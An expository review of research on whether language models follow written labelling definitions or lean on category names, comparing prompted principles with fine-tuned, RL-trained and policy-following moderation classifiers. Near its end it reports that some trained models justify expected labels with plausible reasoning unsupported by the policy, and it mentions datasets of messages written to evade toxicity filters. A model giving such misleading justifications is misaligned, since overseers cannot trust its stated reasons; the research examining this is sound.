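| Mistral 7B | Manifestos | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Protests | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Violence | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Manifestos | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |

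The protest scores fell so far because the exchange affected about 87% of the protest articles, compared with 18% of the manifesto sentences. When every label had a new definition, Mistral scored about 0.02 with the old example labels and between 0.49 and 0.70 with the new ones.

So these models can use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. But the recovery is weak evidence that they follow the definitions. A simple vote among the labels of the nearest examples accounts for much of the gain from retrieval, and that vote would also switch to the new labels.

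The reverse experiment better shows the effect of the written text. Mishra and colleagues kept the original codebook and swapped the labels on the examples. With the examples alone, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the other label of the pair on 69% of the protest articles it had previously put in either category. Adding the codebook to the prompt lowered this to 20%. On manifestos the rate fell from 71% to 9%, but on violence only from 89% to 79%. A codebook can protect a model from misleading examples, at least when its definitions agree with the category names. Part of this protection may come from the names, since the prompt without the codebook did not list them.

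Another control tested the names more directly by replacing PROTEST, RALLY and the others with neutral identifiers, while the definitions and the examples still contradicted each other. On protests, this raised Mistral's agreement with the new definitions from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama's from 0.279 to 0.454. On violence, it added at most 0.03. The familiar names were evidently a large part of what kept the models from following the new definitions on protests, but only a small part on violence.

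### Changing the order and the names

The order of a codebook's entries doesn't affect their meaning, so reversing them shouldn't change any labels. He et al., whose fuller codebooks had greatly improved event coding, tested this on 312 events. Their models generated answers without randomness, so any change was due to the order. On average across the four models, 21.2% of the answers changed with the enriched codebook and 25.5% with the compact one.

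Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625 with the enriched codebook, but around 66 of the 312 answers changed, for a net gain of about two correct ones. A political scientist who ran both versions could therefore get different events in the data despite nearly identical accuracy. The result shows that something other than the content of the rules decided about a fifth of the answers, though it doesn't show that the models relied on names.

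He and colleagues also renamed the labels. With neutral names such as LABEL_1, the models scored a weighted F1 of 0.566 with the compact codebook and 0.519 with the enriched one, so they could often choose the right label from the definitions alone. A prompt with one example per category but no definitions scored 0.152. When He and colleagues instead gave each definition another category's name, the scores fell to 0.105 and 0.081. For example, when the definition of a threat had the name AID, a model still labelled "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree" as THREATEN.

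He and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in these renaming tests, which is that they renamed the entries but left some of the old names elsewhere in the prompt. For instance, the instruction for the enriched codebook still had a rule that "protest to request" counts as PROTEST. In the exchanged version, the sample answers also kept their old names. A model that answered PROTEST may therefore have been following an instruction. The enriched prompt kept more of the old names than the compact one, which might explain why it did slightly worse on both renaming tests. The test of the order does not have this problem.

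Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, found that names can interfere even when they fit their definitions. They generated customer support tickets and wrote policies for them, such as a rule to escalate when a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for money back. The policy appeared only in the definition of one option, and a program worked out the correct answer for each ticket. Guessing would score 0.5. The test covered ordinary language models and small open decision models, including LAYA-TD and VON:

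| Model | Named "escalate" and "hold" | Named A and B | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 0.742 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.909 | 0.835 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.723 | 0.877 | 0.867 |
| VON | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.852 |

Even in the first column, where the names match the definitions, replacing the names with letters raised accuracy by 12 to 15 points for the first three models. Perhaps a ticket from an angry customer sounds like something to escalate, whatever the written policy is. With letters, however, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to 98.6% of the tickets.

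The names made no difference to VON because its software gives the model only the definitions and uses the names only to report the answer. Azizi and colleagues changed one line of code so that LAYA-TD worked the same way, and its accuracy became 0.891 whatever the names were. They then added the names to VON's input. On three ordinary classification tasks, this reduced its accuracy from 0.857 to 0.228 when the names contradicted the definitions. Since the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that the names in the input caused the effect.

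On the same ordinary tasks, LAYA-TD scored 0.849 with names and definitions, 0.856 with names alone and 0.797 with definitions alone. The model could evidently use the definitions, but they added nothing once it had the names. Hiding the names altogether lowered its score to 0.807, so the names are worth keeping when they describe the categories well.

Neutral names can also show whether a revision improves results because of its wording. *When F1 Is Not Enough* used them to check the rewritten entry for "other" in the codebook on political violence. The score for that category still rose under a neutral name, so the improvement must have come from the new text.

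### Definitions borrowed from another policy

A platform may well broaden or narrow what it counts as toxic, though it rarely swaps two of its categories. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied such changes in definition with nine models, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B. Each model labelled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets on toxic, offensive or hateful language. The prompt contained either the category name alone or the name with the dataset's own definition, a definition from another dataset, or labelled examples.

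They first measured how well each model's prior concept fits a definition. They asked the model to describe the concept in its own words, then compared its description with the dataset's definition using six embedding models:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \cos\big(e_k(\text{model's description}),\ e_k(\text{dataset's definition})\big)$$

Here e_k(·) is the list of numbers that embedding model k produces for a text. Some datasets are harder than others, so Casanova and colleagues removed the differences between datasets before relating fit to accuracy. They also added a sixth dataset, which brought the total to 54 pairs of model and dataset. The correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so fit accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts were not associated with higher accuracy.

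That correlation is for prompts without a definition. It stayed positive when the prompt included a definition, and was 0.53 when the prompt included both the definition and examples. This suggests that the model's prior concept still influences its answers, since the fit should not matter if the definition replaces that concept. However, a more capable model might also be better at both describing concepts and classifying texts, which could explain the correlation.

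Models made many of the same errors with every prompt. Other prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the category name. That figure seems to pool eight prompts per dataset, five of which used a definition from another dataset, so it isn't a clean measure of how many errors good instructions can correct.

The averages in the paper allow an estimate for the correct definition alone. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.0%, and 11.3% of the labels changed. With two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or breaks a right answer. Per 1,000 texts, then,

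$$\text{corrected} - \text{broken} = 17, \qquad \text{corrected} + \text{broken} = 113$$

which gives 65 corrected and 48 broken. The definition fixed about 33% of the 197 errors and broke about 6% of the 803 right answers. It was much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models clearly took something useful from it. But because there were so many more right answers to begin with, the damage cancelled most of the benefit.

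Definitions from other datasets turned between 2.2% and 21.0% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and the definition. The highest rate came from Mistral Small 24B with a definition of hate speech on Twitter. The same definition also corrected 73.7% of that model's errors, which suggests that a model that is easy to steer can also be easily steered toward wrong answers.

The borrowed definitions shifted predictions in the expected direction. Narrow definitions, which count only attacks on people for their identity, made the models flag too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. Broad ones, which include rudeness or veiled insults, made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. Accuracy often changed little. One borrowed definition, from a dataset of comments on Fox News articles, averaged 82.6%, slightly above the 82.0% for the correct definitions. But that comparison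 is uneven because the borrowed definition's average leaves out the Fox News comments themselves, which are harder to classify than most.

The models stated their confidence with each answer, but this did not indicate when the definition was wrong. Confidence averaged 88.1% with the correct definitions and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the borrowed ones. This is not very surprising, since stated confidence can reflect how well a post fits the definition in the prompt, and the model has no way to check whether that definition is the right one. Confidence does help to predict which errors will persist. Prompting corrected 51.8% of errors with a stated confidence between 60% and 70%, but only 20.8% of those above 90%.

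### Larger and newer models

In 2023, Fonseca and Cohen tested whether larger models follow written definitions better by rearranging the definitions of scientific and financial concepts. Llama 2 7B and 13B matched the original labels about as often as before, so they apparently relied on the concepts' names. Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched them less often, as expected of models that follow the new definitions. Size alone was not enough, because Falcon 180B behaved like the two smaller Llama models.

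Adherence also depended heavily on which pair of concepts was exchanged. GPT-3.5 followed the definition of natural capital about 90% of the time when it was labeled "manufactured", but followed the definition of financial capital about 2% of the time when it was labeled "human". An average over all pairs would hide this difference, and researchers need to know the results for the pairs in their own codebook.

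*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested every possible pairing of labels and definitions on four datasets. A score of 1 means perfect classification and 0 means chance. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct pairing and an average of 0.74 with the others. On hate speech, the corresponding scores were 0.42 and 0.27.

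These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear which answer counts as correct after a swap. GPT-4's 0.74 means that it mostly ignored the new definitions if the correct answer is the original label, but that it mostly followed them if the correct answer is the label that now carries the right definition. Unlike the three smaller models, GPT-4 declined to answer on the sentence task when the definitions flatly contradicted the labels.

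Mohammadi and colleagues found that correct expert definitions lowered all four models' scores on the sentence task, with GPT-4 falling from 0.86 to 0.80. On the more specialised tasks, the definitions raised GPT-4's score from 0.41 to 0.46 for mental health posts and from 0.33 to 0.36 for hate speech, but Llama 3's score on the mental health posts fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

None of these experiments includes a leading general model of 2026, and He and colleagues caution that larger frontier models may behave differently from theirs. Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models follow definitions better. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rule that puts companies under "human beings", even though the rule contradicts the ordinary meaning of the term. But Azizi and colleagues cite a test in which renaming the options changed the answers of Jev, the commercial decision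 model released in September 2026. A reassignment audit of the current frontier models would provide stronger evidence than either of these tests.

### How definitions can matter and still lose

Some of these results seem to conflict. Models hardly followed exchanged definitions, yet they flagged more or fewer posts when a definition became broader or narrower. A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose that the definition and the name each push the model towards a label, and that the pushes add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by that of the other. Let the definition contribute 1 and the name 2 (invented numbers):

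| Situation | Log-odds | Probability of the label the definition calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Name and definition agree | 1 + 2 = 3 | 95% |
| Neutral name | 1 | 73% |
| Name and definition conflict | 1 − 2 = −1 | 27% |

If the name agrees with the definition, deleting the definition lowers the label's probability from 95% to 88%, so neither the label nor accuracy changes. If they conflict, the model usually follows the name. On a borderline post, the name has almost no effect, so the definition determines the label. Changing the breadth of a definition mostly affects these posts, which may be why it works when swapping labels does not. Examples in the prompt would be a third influence. Real models are unlikely to be this simple, and this account doesn't explain well why many of Mistral's answers matched neither the name nor the definition.

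Exchanging labels is arguably an artificial test, because nobody writes a codebook in which PROTEST means a rally. Such a definition looks like a mistake, so it might be reasonable for a model to go by the label's name instead, and many users would want it to. Mishra and colleagues present the test as a diagnostic and point out that it does not show whether a model can learn a new category boundary. The 3% to 13% adherence in their audit is therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary rules that a model follows.

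The problem remains despite this objection. Azizi and colleagues found that names lowered accuracy when the names fitted their definitions, and He and colleagues changed a fifth of the answers by reversing the order. Neither prompt gave the model a reason to suspect a mistake. Real codebooks also use words in unusual senses. A mob that beats police officers is not a riot in the codebook on Pakistan, and an announced protest is a threat in PLOVER. These conflicts are milder than a full exchange, but they are the cases the rules were written to cover.

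### Checks to run before trusting the labels

Most of these tests need only a few hundred model calls, and several need no labelled data:

1. Collect texts on which the written rule and the everyday meaning give different labels, such as announced protests, or mock insults that the forum allows. Label them by the rule and see how often the model agrees. With 50 such texts and an adherence of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so even a small set will expose a rule that the model ignores.
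2. Replace the category names with neutral ones, keep the definitions, and compare the answers. Azizi and colleagues recommend this because it needs no correct labels. Replace the old names everywhere, including in the instructions, the examples and the sample answer. If many labels change, the names are influencing the decisions. If labelled texts show that accuracy rises, keep the neutral names.
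3. When using letters, also exchange which letter goes with which definition. Give both categories definitions of similar detail, because in an early version of their test, Azizi and colleagues found that models favoured a specific definition over "none of the above applies".
4. Remove the definitions and keep the names. If the labels stay the same on the texts from the first check, the definitions aren't doing their job.
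5. Reverse the order of the entries and count how many individual labels change. Comparing the two accuracy scores is not enough.
6. Before choosing a model, ask each candidate to explain the category in its own words and compare the answer with the policy. The match predicts accuracy only roughly, but the differences show which rules need the most testing.
7. After any change to the prompt, count the answers it corrected and the answers it broke separately.
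8. Repeat the first check whenever the policy changes, especially if the prompt contains labelled examples.

A high confidence score can't replace any of these checks. When names and definitions conflicted in Azizi and colleagues' tests, the decision models tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

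## Principles in the prompt compared with training

Training changes a model's weights, so what the model learns stays in place when the prompt changes. Developers can train a classifier on labelled texts, train a model to apply whatever policy its prompt contains, or train principles into a model's weights, as in Constitutional AI. For anyone who runs a classifier, the main practical difference is what it takes to change a rule afterwards:

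| Approach | Training data | To change a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt of a frozen model | None | Edit the text |
| Training on labelled texts | Texts with their labels | Relabel and retrain |
| Training to apply any policy | Texts with many policies, and the label under each | Edit the text |
| Training on principles | Answers that a model wrote or chose with the help of the principles | Generate new answers and retrain |

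### Training on labelled texts

Wei and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on each of their datasets, using RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model about one-thirtieth the size of FLAN-T5-XXL. RoBERTa-large turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small added layer converts these into one score per category. Training adjusts the weights until the highest score usually matches the human label.

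The table compares the trained classifier with FLAN-UL2 using consolidated principles. The figures are gains in macro-F1, in percentage points, over zero-shot prompting:

| Dataset | Principles | RoBERTa, all training texts | RoBERTa, a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 4.77 | 0.44 | −19.71 |
| Emotions | 15.11 | 17.62 | −41.01 |
| Financial | 14.17 | 16.62 | −52.41 |
| PC1 | 0.04 | −5.26 | – |
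| PC2 | 19.37 | −7.93 | – |

The three public datasets have between 1,000 and 4,000 training texts. Training on all the texts beat prompting with principles by about 2.5 points on emotions and financial news but did 4.3 points worse on irony. PC1 and PC2 have fewer than 200 training products each, and on both the trained classifier did worse than a plain prompt.

The drops with a tenth of the data are suspiciously large. A classifier that gives every text the same label can score at most 0.33 with three categories and 0.25 with four, and RoBERTa probably scored close to this. Training such a model sometimes fails on small datasets, and a more careful setup might have scored much higher with the same texts. The number of texts is also unclear. Wei and colleagues give a range of 78 to 174, but a tenth of 1,000 to 4,000 would be 100 to 400. The test sets for irony and PC2 are ten times as large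 as 78 and 174. Principles are still the safer choice with so few labels, but the table probably exaggerates their advantage.

Petridis and colleagues compared the principles they had learned from errors with LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights. These are the F1 scores, with each text routed to the most suitable set of principles:

| Method | Parl-S | Parl-M | OpenAI | ETHOS | Liar | Sarcasm | Mean |
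|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned principles, routed | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Two of the four wins for principles were by only 0.01, and the scores for principles are averages of three runs, while LoRA apparently had only one. LoRA's higher mean comes from its large wins on Parl-S and Parl-M, which contain messages that people wrote to get past a toxicity filter. Those labels must follow a pattern that five rounds of rule-writing missed. The pattern could be a real feature of veiled abuse, or just a habit of the people who wrote the messages, in which case learning it would not help on real posts. On ETHOS, LoRA scored below even the zero-shot prompt (0.77), so the training may not have gone well there.

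With enough good labels, training usually works better than prompting with written principles. OpenAI promotes the flexibility of written policies, but its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled texts can still do better than its models reasoning from a policy. *BARRED* (2026) likewise describes models that accept any policy as less accurate than models fine-tuned for a single task.

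### How fixed categories make a model harder to steer

Llama Guard 4 is a safety model from Meta with 12 billion weights, trained to detect a fixed list of harms in what users ask chatbots and what chatbots answer. Majumdar and colleagues tested it on Bluesky posts, first with its own categories and then with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. They compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general model it derives from. The last column shows how many of the verified organisations' posts, all of them harmless, each one flagged:

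| Model | Policy | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |

Bluesky's policy removed more than two thirds of Llama Guard's false alarms on organisations' posts, but Llama Guard remained far behind the general model, Llama 4 Scout. Given the policy, it found only 61% of the violations among posts that Bluesky had already labelled, compared with 96% for Llama 4 Scout. Fixed categories may not be the only cause, because Llama 4 Scout is a much larger model and Llama Guard was trained for chatbots, not social media.

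There is a good reason to expect such training to reduce steerability, though. If every training text xᵢ comes with the same policy P₀, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, P_0)$$

A model can make this small without using P₀ at all, and it may gradually lose whatever ability it had to apply a different policy. This fits Mishra and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on labels mostly failed to make models follow a codebook more closely.

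Now suppose that the same text appears twice in training, once with a policy that forbids it and once with a policy that allows it. A model that ignores the policy gives the same probability q of a violation both times, and its loss on the pair is

$$-\log q - \log(1-q) \;\ge\; 2\log 2 \approx 1.39$$

The minimum is at q = 0.5, a coin toss. But a model that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero, so training on pairs like this pushes it to use the policy.

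### Reinforcement learning with the policy in the prompt

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models on three moderation tasks from Meta's products and kept the policy in the prompt throughout. Instead of copying a correct answer, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, each with its reasoning, and receives a reward R for each. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above average for the group and less likely if it is below:

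$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here μ_R is the mean reward of the group and σ_R is its standard deviation. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise, and one of the group's four answers is correct. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the others.

With a few hundred labelled examples, results often matched or beat those of ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands. This is plausible if the model can already reach the right answer and only needs to do so more reliably. On one task, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised single-attempt accuracy from 72% to 82%, which closed much of the gap to the fine-tuned model's accuracy with several attempts.

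Even a few hundred examples may be more than necessary. When all the answers to a text earn the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that text. Liu and colleagues had a model answer each of 677 training texts six times and found 61 on which the answers disagreed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677, though this result comes from a single task. Finding the texts on which answers disagree requires no labels, so a platform could have its experts label only those.

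Rewarding only the label shrank the models' explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, leaving them with almost no content. Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for length and for reasoning that another model judged to follow the policy's criteria. On one task, the added rewards raised the F1 of Qwen3 8B from 0.49 to 0.61, though the confidence intervals overlap.

This is a much better result for training than Llama Guard's, and the policy can still be edited. But the study did not test the effect of editing it. If each task kept the same policy throughout training, the model could have learned to perform the task without using most of the policy, as the formula for a fixed policy suggests. The reward for reasoning may counteract this by giving the model some reason to use the text.

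### Models trained to apply any policy

OpenAI went further with Safety Reasoner, an internal model trained on many labelling tasks with written policies. According to OpenAI, the reward was for matching the judgments of human experts. The company's two gpt-oss-safeguard models are open versions of the same approach. In OpenAI's hardest test, a model receives several policies at once and counts as right only if its labels are correct for all of them:

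| Model | All labels correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

The last two are the general models from which the gpt-oss-safeguard models were made. The 14-point gap between the larger pair would look smaller if accuracy were measured one policy at a time. With ten policies and independent errors, it would correspond to accuracies of 92.6% and 89.4% per policy. On two public datasets, the special training raised F1 by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

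Several other developers train on conflicting cases like the pair in the calculation above. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) calls this "Contradictory Example Training" and reports that a model with 9 billion weights trained this way is at least as accurate as frontier models in seven areas of harm. *SingGuard* (2026) also uses training examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules.

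The most direct test comes from images. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, collected 265 images and paired each with several policies. A picture of a naked body in a textbook might be fine under a medical policy and forbidden under one for families. They first trained the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to apply policies in random order, then trained it on pairs with an additional penalty:

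$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\ m - [\,s(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{policy that forbids}) - s(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{policy that allows})\,]\big)$$

Here s is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", and m is the margin by which the two scores should differ. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the penalty is 0.6. The model can reduce the penalty only by responding to the change of policy, not by becoming stricter or more lenient overall.

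Song and colleagues also devised a Policy Shift Score, which gives credit only when a model handles a change of policy for the same image correctly. In percent, the results for policies from the families used in training and for new policies were:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Shift score, familiar | Shift score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
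| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| The same model, after training | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |

A model can learn that the policy matters and still misjudge what an unfamiliar policy requires. Training made a small model far more responsive to the policy, and much of this carried over to new policies. Its accuracy carried over less well, falling by 16 points on new policies to below that of Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training.

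Shieldstral has a similar problem. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained this 3-billion-weight model to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" For part of the training data, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that they fell into one category of harm but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text appeared with a question about each category, with the answer "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. Adding these texts raised F1 from 61.1 to 84.4 on a set of separately designed categories. The finished model scored 91.3 on the final test, close to the 94.1 of the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

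On Bluesky, however, Shieldstral flagged 34% of the random posts, and its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general Mistral model that Majumdar and colleagues used as its baseline. It missed almost nothing, with a recall of 0.96, but its precision was only 0.07. The design of the original test may explain why it did not reveal this problem. Calvi and colleagues deliberately chose categories that differ in the type of harm rather than its severity, and they tested each category with a single short question. Bluesky's policy is far longer, and its rules on rudeness largely concern degree, so a model that distinguishes violence from kidnapping well can still misjudge how much swearing the platform allows.

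In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to judge a text against a list of policies and to reason only about the difficult ones. They tested the result on policies from 20 categories that they had left out of the training:

| Model | Training for moderation | F1 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | None | 88.8 | 3.9 |
| AdaGuard 4B, reasoning on difficult policies | Any policy | 88.2 | 7.5 |
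| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | Any policy | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| AdaGuard 4B, no reasoning | Any policy | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 85.9 | 17.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed categories | 73.7 | 0.8 |

The times are averages over this test and several public ones. A general model with no special training scored best, even though the test texts came from the same process as AdaGuard's training data. Training did help the small model, raising its F1 from 74.8 to 80.1 when Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored less than a point higher than the general model it came from, so its large lead in OpenAI's own test may not extend to other people's policies.

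Special training therefore seems mainly to let a small model do what a larger general model can already do with a good prompt. That can save a lot of memory, although AdaGuard was slower than Gemma whenever it reasoned.

### Training principles into the weights

In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer using a written principle and then rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers makes the model more likely to give such answers without the principle in its prompt. Next, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's related method, deliberative alignment, teaches its reasoning models the company's safety policies so that the models can reason about them. Petridis and colleagues were inspired by Constitutional AI but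 left the principles in the prompt, where people can still edit them.

Once a model has been trained on the principles, the prompt doesn't have to include them, and a user can't remove them by changing it. But editing the constitution has no effect until someone generates new answers and trains the model again. Training suits principles that should hold in every conversation, such as not helping with violence, but it would be a poor way to handle one forum's rule on mock insults.

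Such training can also work against a prompt. *LPG* (2026) reports that models left to reason freely tend to skim the policy and rely instead on the ideas of safety they learned in training.

### Which approach suits which task

Someone with no labels or only a few dozen should write principles and use any labels to test them. With a few hundred, a team with the computers and expertise can use reinforcement learning. With thousands, it is worth training a classifier and comparing it with the prompt on the same test set. Labels are slow to collect, though. At Meta, expert reviewers need about two months of training before they start, and then produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues estimate that going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months.

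A platform that revises its policy every few months would barely finish relabelling its data before the next revision. For a stable task, such as sorting news into positive and negative, a trained classifier can stay in use long enough to justify the work of labelling and training.

Small trained models are more practical when there are many posts to check. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. At the speed they measured, 49 posts a minute, checking each day's posts against the full policy would take about 53 copies of Gemma 4 running around the clock. Gemini 3.5 cost them between $26 and $49 for 4,000 posts, depending on how much of the policy the prompt contained. At that rate, checking every post would cost roughly $24,000 to $46,000 a day. The real figures would be lower because many posts have no images.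 Shieldstral, by contrast, runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

Prompting and training can work together. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers on all content and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. If a filter passed on 5% of Bluesky's posts, three copies of Gemma 4 would be enough to check them. The filter needs high recall because the larger model never receives the posts that the filter misses. Even with such filters, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

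A written policy is the obvious choice if people need to inspect the rules. Many of these models also write out their reasoning, but it is not a reliable record of why a text got its label. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include invented content that does not match the policy it was asked to apply. Liu and colleagues found that some of their models learned to justify the expected label with plausible reasoning that had no basis in the policy. *LPG* makes the output easier to check by having the model list the numbers of the rules a text violates, so that a moderator can look up those rules and see whether they apply.
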